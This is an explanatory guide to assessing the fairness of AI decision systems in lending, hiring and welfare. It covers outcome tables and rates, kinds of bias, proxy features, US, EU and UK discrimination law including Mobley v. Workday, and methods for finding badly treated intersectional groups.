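# Fairness assessment of AI systems: choosing groups and metrics, finding the source of a gap and reducing it

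## What a fairness assessment compares

A fairness assessment is a study of an AI system that makes or informs decisions about people. It compares how the system treats different groups, such as women and men or older and younger applicants, and reports which groups fare worse, by how much and why. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to judge whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial, and public agencies to select welfare claims for investigation. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces the concern with fairness to before machine learning, when psychometricians in the 1960s began studying whether educational tests that predict success at school or work are fair.

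Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, the manual of a free software package for this work, sets out four steps: name the harm, name the groups that might suffer it, find a number that measures it, and compare that number across the groups. An assessor who follows these steps learns whether there is a gap between groups and how large it is. People who commission an assessment usually also want to know what causes the gap and whether it is unjust, which measurement alone can't establish. Someone has to investigate the system's data and design to find the cause, and judge what people are owed to decide whether the gap is unjust.

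An example in the ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, separates a gap from its cause and its lawfulness. A bank tests its new credit model and calculates that women tend to get lower scores. The cause could be that few women borrowed in the past, so the model fits men's repayment patterns and underrates women, even if the women in the data repaid more reliably. Or past loan officers may have turned women down out of prejudice, and the model has learned to do the same. The bank may be acting lawfully if it can show that using the system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, so two banks with the same gap could deserve quite different verdicts, depending on its cause and their justification.

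### From application to label

Most systems of this kind follow the same steps. The system receives inputs about a person, such as income, occupation and credit history. A model, usually a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases, turns the inputs into a score, often an estimate of how likely some outcome is. The organisation sets a threshold, and a score above it produces the positive output, here an approved loan. Later the borrower repays or doesn't, and the bank records that outcome as the label. Labels are used both to train the model and to test it.

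A score need not come from machine learning. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Setting a threshold of 30 turns the index into a crude classifier for diabetes risk. The index tends to be too high for tall people, so the classifier's mistakes affect one group more than another, although nobody designed it that way.

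Choosing a threshold means choosing which mistakes to risk. If a bad loan and a wrongly refused loan cost the bank the same, and the score is a reliable probability of repayment, the bank loses least by approving everyone above 50%. If a bad loan costs more, the bank should require a higher score. Sometimes a person uses the score to make the decision, as a judge does with a defendant's risk score. The assessor then has to state whether the comparison concerns the scores or the judge's decisions.

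The last step in the sequence is only partly observed, because a bank sees repayment only from people it lent to. No one observes whether the refused applicants would have repaid, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "selective labels". Any figure for "creditworthy people refused" therefore rests on an estimate or an assumption.

### The table of outcomes

This example assumes that gap does not exist. Group A has 1,000 loan applicants, and 500 of them would repay. The system approves 400 of these 500 and 100 of the 500 who would not repay.

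| Group A | Would repay (positive label) | Would not repay (negative label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (positive output) | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 500 |
| Refused (negative output) | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Every rate that an assessment of such a system reports is one number from this table divided by another.

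| Rate | Definition | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group whose label is positive | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that gets the positive output | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| False negative rate | Among people whose label is positive, the share given a negative output | 100 / 500 = 20% |
| False positive rate | Among people whose label is negative, the share given a positive output | 100 / 500 = 20% |
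| Precision | Among people given a positive output, the share whose label is positive | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| Accuracy | Share of the group for whom output and label agree | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Impact ratio | The group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often | 1.00 if no group has a higher selection rate |

The denominators matter more than the names. The denominator of the false negative rate is everyone who would repay, which is a column in the first table, so the rate measures how likely an applicant who would repay is to be refused. The denominator of precision is everyone approved, which is a row, so precision measures the share of the lender's approved loans that would be repaid. Technical reports often give the true positive rate, or "recall", instead of the false negative rate. The two add up to 100%, so group A's recall is 80%. Precision is also called "positive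 predictive value".

The same 20% and 80% recur throughout Group A's figures, but real tables are seldom so uniform. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 applicants would repay and the bank approves everyone. Accuracy is 95% and the false negative rate is zero, but the false positive rate is 100% because the bank approves all 50 applicants who would not repay. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with a forecaster who always predicts that a given person will not die in traffic next year. The forecaster is nearly always right but is useless for judging risk. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, which matters in a fairness assessment because they usually hurt different people.

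To compare groups, the assessor fills in one such table for each and then subtracts or divides. New York City, in *The Rules of the City of New York*, prescribes division for audits of hiring software. Its own example of a selection rate is 100 Hispanic women who apply for a job, of whom 40 get an interview, which makes 40%. The impact ratio follows from two such rates. If the bank approves 400 of 1,000 applicants in a group B, then

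impact ratio of group B = selection rate of group B / selection rate of the group selected most often = 40% / 50% = 0.80

The same gap, as a difference, is 10 percentage points. Neither form is right in general, and they can give very different impressions. When a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the impact ratio is 0.98, which looks nearly equal. But the lender refuses 4% of the second group, twice the 2% it refuses in the first.

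Error rates calculated from very few people can also mislead. The Fairlearn manual demonstrates the software on 18 invented people in three groups, whose false positive rates are 100%, 0% and 67%. The differences are unreliable because the group at 100% contains only two people with a negative label, and the group at 0% contains only one. The manual therefore recommends printing the number of people beside each rate.

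### When "positive" is bad news

In the loan table, a positive output is what the applicant wants, so the most obviously harmful error is the false negative, which denies loans to 100 applicants who would have repaid. False positives can also hurt applicants, since a borrower who cannot repay ends up with a debt and a default on file. In fraud detection, by contrast, a positive output means that an investigator opens a case, so false positives put honest people under suspicion. An assessor who is used to checking false negative rates in hiring, and does the same for welfare fraud, will measure how often fraud goes undetected but miss the harm to honest claimants.

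Which outcome counts as "positive" can vary even within one field. Many lenders train their models to predict default, which makes default the positive outcome, and Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion. Under that convention, the 100 creditworthy people in group A whom the bank refused are false positives instead of false negatives. The selection rate becomes the refusal rate, so the "group selected most often" is the one the bank refuses most often, and an impact ratio below 1 means that a group is refused less often than that one.

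Assessors can avoid this problem by writing each rate out in words, such as "of the applicants who would have repaid, the share refused", before comparing anything.

### What "bias" can mean

When a newspaper reports that an assessment "found bias", the word could mean a technical fault, a social injustice or a breach of the law, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

Statistical bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) contrast it with random error, which may distort a single result but balances out on average. Mitchell and colleagues define it as a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. The sample may leave some people out, or the measurements may be worse for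 one group than for another. In their lending example, records of past repayment often cover only formal banks, and immigrant communities have historically borrowed more from informal lenders, so the records understate how reliably those borrowers repay, an error that better records would reduce.

Social bias (Mitchell and colleagues write "societal") remains even when the data are perfectly accurate. Suppose employers long kept a group out of well-paid work, so its members have lower incomes, and people on lower incomes do miss more payments. A model that predicts those missed payments correctly has no statistical bias with respect to them, but its predictions still disadvantage the group because of the earlier exclusion. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which contain both kinds of bias because they reflect policing as well as offending. Measuring crime perfectly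 would remove the statistical bias, but the figures would still reflect social conditions and society's choices about what counts as a crime. They add that social bias may have no technical solution. Schwartz and colleagues use "systemic bias" for much the same thing, and stress that it can arise without any prejudiced individual, when a majority follows existing rules. They also list human bias, the mental shortcuts of the people who build a system or read its scores.

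Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion. It has two main forms in US law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. European Union law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

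In both US and EU law, a measured gap can support a claim of discrimination but does not settle it. Under the US test for employers, as described in the law firm Hinckley Allen's briefing *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, the claimant first shows that a practice has a disparate effect, and a measured gap is evidence for this step. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still point to an equally effective practice that does less harm. In the EU, a statistical disparity may be enough for a court to presume discrimination, according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026). The organisation then has to prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment.

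A system can be unfair even when an assessment finds no gap between groups. American disability law protects an individual whom a test screens out because of a disability, and it can require an employer to adapt the procedure for that person. Schwartz and colleagues warn that comparing group averages may not detect this kind of exclusion.

Writers on fairness define "bias" differently. The ICO treats bias as a trait of decision-making and discrimination as the adverse effects that result from it, while Grazioso and colleagues include unfairness in their definition of bias and treat statistical bias separately. It is therefore worth checking which definition an assessor who reports "bias" is using.

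### Why a system that never sees the group can still produce a gap

A system can discriminate by sex or race even if nobody gave it that information, although people often argue that it can't. Suppose a company has to cut jobs, and its software recommends dismissing everyone who works part-time. If most of the part-time staff are women, most of the people it recommends dismissing will be women.

| | Staff | Part-time | Keep their jobs |
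|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Men | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The software has no record of anyone's sex. Even so, only 40% of women keep their jobs compared with 90% of men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.44. Working hours are a proxy feature here, meaning an input that carries information about group membership. The ICO also uses working hours as an example.

A single obvious proxy would be easy to spot, but it is harder to notice hundreds of inputs that are each only faintly related to the group. Barocas and colleagues mention visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One such fact is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history can reveal it fairly well. If a model was using gender and the developer deletes that column, retraining will tend to recover the same information from the other columns,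 and the new model will behave much like the old one. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains why this remedy, usually called "fairness through unawareness", fails, and points out that names on a CV can reveal gender on their own.

A short, hand-picked list of inputs may carry little information about the group apart from the protected characteristic itself. In that case, deleting the characteristic does remove that information. But Barocas and colleagues note that the right medication sometimes depends on race in legitimate ways, where race correlates with underlying causes, and a system that has to ignore race can harm the patient.

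Leaving the protected characteristic out of the inputs rules out the most direct kind of disparate treatment, a rule that names the group, but it does not prevent disparate impact. An organisation that also keeps no record of group membership cannot fill in the table of outcomes for each group, so it cannot find out whether a gap exists. The ICO therefore tells organisations that they may need a dataset containing protected characteristics to test a system, even if the system never uses them to make decisions.

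## Setting the scope: the decision, the harm and the law

An employer that orders "a fairness assessment of our hiring software" has not specified what to measure. The software may rank applicants, reject some outright or only suggest names to a recruiter, and each of these can show a different gap. Before seeing any results, the assessor and the employer should agree in writing which decision they are assessing, whom it affects, what harm it could do and what they will compare it with. Otherwise, someone can pick the version with the best-looking results.

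### The decision and the part of the process under test

It helps to write the decision as a sentence about what a person does, such as "the recruiter invites the applicant to an interview", so that assessors can count how often it happens. "Candidate suitability" can't be counted this way because it describes a quality of the applicant rather than a decision.

The assessor then chooses whether to test the scores, the output after a threshold is applied, or the whole process, including what staff do. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a company. Software scores every application and recommends those above a threshold. Recruiters then choose whom to interview from the recommended list.

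| | Women | Men | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Recommended by the software | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Interviewed | 150 | 240 | 0.63 |

An assessor who tests only the recommendations finds no gap. But recruiters interview half of the recommended women and 80% of the recommended men, so over the whole process women get interviews at less than two-thirds of the rate for men. The cause may be the recruiters' choices or the software's scores. If the software placed most of the men near the top of the list and recruiters stopped reading before the end, the ranking produced the gap even though women and men were recommended at equal rates.

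The company should usually test the whole process, since that determines what happens to applicants. It should still record scores, recommendations and staff decisions separately, because otherwise it could find a gap and not know where it arose.

The people affected may include some who never appear in the records. A lender's files cover applicants, but online advertising also lets lenders choose who sees an offer. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, warns in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that lenders can use this targeting to steer people towards worse products. An assessment that starts with the application form will miss such steering.

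### Types of harm and who pays for each error

Fairlearn distinguishes two types of harm that its software can measure. An allocation harm occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds an opportunity, a resource or information, as when hiring software rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than from another. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works much better for one group than for another, as when speech-to-text software makes 5 mistakes per 100 words for most speakers and 20 for speakers of a regional dialect.

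The type of harm affects which figures to report. For a job screen, the assessor compares rates between groups. For speech-to-text, the number of mistakes per word also matters on its own, because software that gets 40% of words wrong for one group and 42% for another is useless to both despite the small gap. Fairlearn therefore suggests also reporting the result for the worst-served group when the aim is a minimum standard for everyone. A single product can do both kinds of harm. If interview software transcribes some accents badly and then scores the transcripts, people with those accents get worse service and lose jobs because of it.

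The next step is to write down whom each type of error harms. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" don't identify these people, who are often not the ones running the system.

| Error | Who bears the cost | What it costs them | Does the organisation notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software rejects a qualified applicant | The applicant, and to a lesser extent the employer | A chance at the job; a good employee | Rarely, because nobody meets the applicant |
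| Hiring software recommends an unqualified applicant | The employer, and another applicant if interviews are limited | Staff time; an interview | Usually, at the interview |
| A fraud model flags an honest benefit claimant | The claimant and anyone who lives on the benefit | An investigation, perhaps a suspended payment | Only if investigators record that they found nothing |
| A fraud model misses a false claim | Taxpayers | The money paid out | Rarely |
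| Speech software garbles an interview answer | The applicant | A low score for words they never said | Only if someone listens to the recording |

The last column matters because organisations correct the errors they notice. Recruiters complain about weak candidates who reach an interview, but they never meet the strong candidates who were rejected. The company responds to the complaints by raising the threshold, which makes it reject more qualified applicants.

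### What to compare the system with

A gap between groups shows how the system treats them relative to each other, but an organisation deciding whether to adopt the system also needs to know what would happen without it. The usual comparison is with the process the system would replace, in which staff decide unaided. For example, a benefits office could compare how often it investigates honest claimants when caseworkers decide with how often it does so in a trial of a model.

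| Share of honest claimants investigated | Born abroad | Born in the country | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 6% | 3% | 2.0 | 3 points |
| Model | 4% | 1.5% | 2.7 | 2.5 points |

The model's ratio is worse, but honest claimants in both groups face fewer investigations than before. A report based only on the model's row would correctly state that foreign-born claimants face 2.7 times the risk, but it would omit that their risk fell by a third.

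Few organisations have measured the old process this carefully. They can run the new system silently on cases that staff are already deciding, so that both assess the same people in the same months. The office still won't know the truth about claimants nobody investigated, so it also needs to investigate a random sample. Comparing this year's model with last year's caseworkers takes less work but gives much weaker evidence, because the claimants may have changed too.

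Comparing the system with another model is also useful. If a simpler rule predicts just as well but with a smaller gap between groups, the organisation will struggle to defend the system it chose. American employment law makes this comparison a formal step in disparate-impact claims.

### United States: the statutes remain but federal enforcement has changed

The law determines which characteristics an assessment has to cover and what can justify a gap. In the United States, the legal position on disparate impact changed considerably between April 2025 and December 2026, mainly because federal agencies took a different approach. Congress did not amend the main statutes.

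Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directs agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute or stop a private person from suing. It led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, to stop using disparate impact in their enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

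**Credit.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, included an "effects test" that applied disparate impact to lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026, with effect from 21 July. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the removal on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some other statutes, partly because their text refers to effects. The bureau finds no such language in the credit act, and notes that the original regulators relied solely on congressional reports.

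The Senate report is a problem for the bureau because it told courts and agencies that they were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", a passage the CFPB itself quotes. NCLC adds that regulators of both parties read the act this way for about fifty years, while Congress amended it several times without objecting. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike the rule down. It argues that the rule contradicts the statute, and that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comment and answered the comments inadequately. The case is pending, and the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

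Under the new text, a lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally disadvantage a protected group. Other laws still cover unintended effects. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, allows disparate-impact claims. For car loans and credit cards, borrowers have to rely on state law, and NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. A lender that operates nationally may therefore need to test its mortgage model everywhere and its credit card model for some states.

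**Employment.** Disparate impact began in this field. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a school diploma or an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither was significantly related to performance in those jobs, and the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, sets out the federal government's current, much narrower reading of that text.

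The Office of Legal Counsel accepts the statute's three steps but changes how hard each one is to meet. It would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are related to the job, so that an employer loses only if a practice has no plausible connection to the work. Claimants would have to prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap, and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well, including on cost. The Office bases this position on the view that unequal results matter only as evidence of likely intent.

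Former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal in July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that concerns results. They object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also warn that employers would have wide latitude to use AI screening tools that nobody has checked against the requirements of the job.

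The opinion binds the EEOC, which asked for it, but it is not a court ruling or a change in legislation, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Even so, its practical effects are growing. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, the source of the "four-fifths rule" for impact ratios, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In December 2026 the commission also voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of employers' workforces, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

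### Mobley v. Workday

One closely watched private lawsuit shows how much can depend on the scope of an assessment. Workday sells business software, including recruitment tools, and says that more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and been rejected for all of them. Some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs see as a sign of automated screening. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have indicated his race. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

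In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them bring further claims as a class action. Workday opposed that request on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective. A hearing on both motions is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports on filings in which Workday in effect disputes what should be assessed. The company describes three separate features, built by two companies, which each customer switches on and configures for itself, and says recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

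Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair challenge to evidence based on individual experiences, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply, but it doesn't show that the features are harmless. Testing that would require comparing rejection rates by group at similar employers with and without each feature, using records that include age. The court has not ruled on any of these points.

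### State laws

States are setting their own rules as federal agencies withdraw, and those rules are moving in different directions. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad act that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful differences in both treatment and impact. Users also had to carry out impact assessments. The state has since repealed and replaced the act, so compliance guides based on the 2024 text are out of date. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City's Local Law 144 goes further on measurement by requiring audits of some hiring tools.

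### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act treats many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as "high-risk". Their developers will have to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap, so developers will have to choose and defend their own. Article 4a covers the use of sensitive personal data to find and reduce bias.

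These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The delay affects only the AI Act. EU equality law already prohibits indirect discrimination, whether a person or a model applies the rule, and an employer can't use the later dates as a defence.

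In the United Kingdom, the Equality Act 2010 covers indirect discrimination, which arises from a "provision, criterion or practice" that an organisation applies to everyone, such as a score threshold. Such a rule is unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage, and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

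Claimants do not have to explain why the disadvantage arises. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that ethnic-minority and older candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that they had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why. An organisation that uses AI therefore cannot escape a claim merely because its model is too complicated for anyone to explain the gap.

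### Measuring when no regulator asks

Lawyers and labour economists who spoke to Bloomberg Government mostly thought that American employers should keep measuring gaps that federal agencies no longer pursue, because applicants and state authorities can still sue. Dubravka Tosic, who analyses statistics for discrimination cases, said that companies defend such suits with documentation and data. Another adviser pointed out that courts may not hear disputes over today's decisions until after the current administration has left office. A gap is also sometimes the first sign of bad labels or missing data, which the organisation would want to fix even if there were no risk of a lawsuit.

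The opposing view is that measurement leads to quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for gaps will start managing their workforce by race. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did better than others, and the city, fearing a disparate-impact claim, threw out the results, which denied promotion to candidates who had earned it. The Court held that the city had broken the law.

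The worry is reasonable even when a company measures voluntarily. A manager who sees an impact ratio of 0.70 may want to raise it, and adjusting who gets selected is quicker than finding out what is wrong with the test. *Ricci* shows that employers can react this way, though one case can't show how often they do. The former EEOC leaders complain that the Justice Department offered no evidence that the doctrine causes race-based decisions.

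The ruling in *Ricci* also leaves room for measurement. The majority said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The city instead discarded results after candidates had relied on them. A team can stay closer to what the ruling permits by testing a system on past cases before launch and stating in the scope that, if it finds a gap, it will check the labels, the data and the relevance of each input to the job, without aiming for a target ratio. Some legal risk remains, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Setting different thresholds for different groups is riskier.

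The assessment should also cover majority groups. The Office of Legal Counsel interprets disparate-impact law as protecting them equally. An economist told Bloomberg Government that employers increasingly ask for analyses by race, sex and age together, including analyses of practices that may disadvantage white men.

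## Choosing the groups and finding out who belongs to them

An assessment can find gaps only between groups that someone has decided to compare. A bank that compares only women with men will not discover that it refuses older women more often than anyone else, and it can't compare ethnic groups if it has no record of applicants' ethnicity. Finding out who belongs to each group is often harder than choosing the groups, because many organisations have never asked people for this information and the law bars some of them from asking.

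### Drawing up the list

The assessment starts with the legally protected characteristics, which depend on the decision as well as the country. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compares two American lending statutes. Both cover race, colour, religion, national origin and sex. Only the Fair Housing Act covers disability and family status, and only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. Mortgage lenders are subject to both acts, so their list of protected characteristics is longer than a credit card company's.

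Auditors can identify further groups by considering how a system works. For speech-to-text software, Fairlearn suggests comparing native with non-native speakers, and speakers of different dialects. Skin tone matters for any system that uses a camera, because exposure settings that suit light skin can lose detail in dark skin. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, combines demographic traits with image conditions. An auditor could use it to find, for example, that a system works for dark-skinned people in daylight but fails indoors. Software that reads CVs may mark people down for gaps in employment, so parents returning to work are a group worth checking.

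The assessor should then ask the people affected. Welfare claimants who work irregular shifts may have noticed that a change in monthly pay tends to trigger an investigation. A developer on a fixed salary might never think to test for this. Complaints files, trade unions and disability organisations are good places to start.

Last, the assessor should add groups that combine characteristics, such as older women or Black disabled applicants. Some will be too small to give reliable rates, but the assessor should still list them and report how many people each contains. Like the rest of the scope, the list should be final before anyone sees results.

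### How categories can hide a gap

American law protects workers against age discrimination from the age of 40, so an employer might simply compare applicants under 40 with everyone else.

| Age | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 40 and over | 1,000 | 290 | 29% |
| *of whom 40 to 54* | 700 | 245 | 35% |
| *of whom 55 and over* | 300 | 45 | 15% |

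Applicants aged 55 and over get interviews at half the rate of those under 40. Comparing only two age bands, split at 40, hides this gap. The impact ratio is then 0.97, close to equal, because applicants aged 40 to 54 get interviews at an above-average rate and raise the rate for the whole older band.

Broad ethnic categories cause the same problem. "Asian" in American statistics includes people of Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese origin, whose incomes and occupations differ considerably. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) studied small-business loans and traced errors in some of their estimates to differences between countries of origin within that category. Skin tone has no natural categories, so any division into "lighter" and "darker" is a choice that, according to Fairlearn, could obscure a problem.

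It is best to record exact ages and detailed ethnic categories, and to merge them only for a stated reason. Trying new age bands after seeing the results is risky because some bands will show a gap by chance, and someone who wants to report no gap can pick bands that don't show one.

### Why single characteristics are not enough

A system can have equal selection rates by race and by sex and still reject everyone in some combinations of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four groups of equal size, in which the system selects all the men of race 1, all the women of race 2 and nobody else.

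| Selection rate | Race 1 | Race 2 | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An assessor who looks only at the totals finds an impact ratio of 1.00 for race and 1.00 for sex. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, but milder cases can arise without any intent to deceive. A developer who adjusts a model until the totals match has no reason to notice gaps between the groups within the table. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised the totals but left substantial gaps between intersectional groups (those defined by two or more characteristics).

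In the best-known real example, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that labelled photographed faces as male or female. Error rates were up to 34 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The products are long out of date, so the figure can't be used to judge current software, but the study made testing by skin tone and sex together much more common.

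A large gap for an intersectional group can be the sum of separate disadvantages rather than an effect of the combination itself. Suppose a system selects 60% of white men, 50% of white women and 50% of Black men. If being a woman and being Black each lower the rate by 10 points independently, the expected rate for Black women is 40%. A rate of 25% would suggest an additional disadvantage specific to Black women.

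Shukla (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, argues that many audits miss this distinction and report any group that fares worse than each characteristic alone would predict. Shukla tested 13 open language models on 10,000 invented Indian personas with six identity attributes. The separate effects of these attributes could account for much of what such audits report as intersectional bias, but some true interactions remained. In every model, the largest interaction was between gender identity and sexual orientation. All but one model also showed an interaction between caste and class.

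The distinction helps when looking for a cause, since a sum of two effects suggests two separate problems to fix. But the Black women in the example are selected 20 points less often than white men either way, so the assessor should report their rate in both cases.

### Searching for groups nobody listed

Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide a population into 1,024 combinations, too many to examine by hand. Kearns and colleagues turn the search for a badly treated group into a prediction problem. In fraud detection, for example, the auditor would take only the honest claimants and train a simple second model to predict, from protected characteristics alone, which of them the system flagged. If it predicts well, the flags are related to those characteristics, and the rule it has learned describes a group, such as foreign-born men under 30, whose false positive rate differs from that of honest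 claimants in general.

The search ranks groups by size as well as by gap. For selection rates, the score is

score = group's share of the population × difference between its selection rate and everyone's

A group that makes up 2% of the population and has a rate 25 points below average scores 0.005, the same as a group that makes up half the population and has a rate 1 point below average. Weighting by size keeps the search from focusing on tiny groups whose results may be due to chance, but it also means a small group can fare very badly and still pass.

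Kearns and colleagues tried the method on data about 1,994 American communities. A model predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime, while the auditor searched for unfairly treated groups using 18 attributes, mostly about race. Each time the auditor found a group with an unequal false positive rate, training then had to account for that group. The resulting models were fairer to these groups and still made useful predictions. This is evidence that the search can work on real data, but the data described whole communities rather than individual people, and the researchers did not check the results on held-out data.

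Kearns and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, searching for a badly treated group is as hard as a learning problem for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. More computing power will therefore not necessarily make the search reliable, and a search that finds no such group does not prove that none exists.

An unrestricted search would always find a group with a high error rate, because any imperfect system has a 100% error rate for the group "everyone it got wrong". Kearns and colleagues avoid this by considering only groups defined by a simple rule about protected characteristics. Even then, an auditor should confirm each finding on new data. The rule may also be hard to act on, since a weighted sum of 18 attributes doesn't correspond to any group that a manager or a court would recognise.

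Outside auditors may only be able to submit test cases and see the outputs. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method that chooses informative test cases and identifies the parts of the data where the gap is largest. A modified version can handle a system's owner who falsifies some answers to hide a gap, provided that the chance of a false answer stays below one half.

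All these searches need to know each person's protected characteristics.

### Asking people or linking records

The most direct way to learn who belongs to a group is to ask people. US federal guidelines prefer self-reported race, according to Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez. An employer can put the questions on a separate form, explain that the answers are only for testing, and hide them from recruiters. Some people will not answer, and research cited by Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that willingness to report race is related to economic outcomes. The employer can check part of this problem by comparing selection rates for people who answered and people who didn't.

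Existing records are easier to get but often contain an official's impression of someone's race. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez describe evidence that mortgage lenders are more likely to contradict an applicant's stated race when the two belong to different racial groups. Recorded impressions still have some value for assessing prejudice, because a prejudiced official reacts to the race they perceive.

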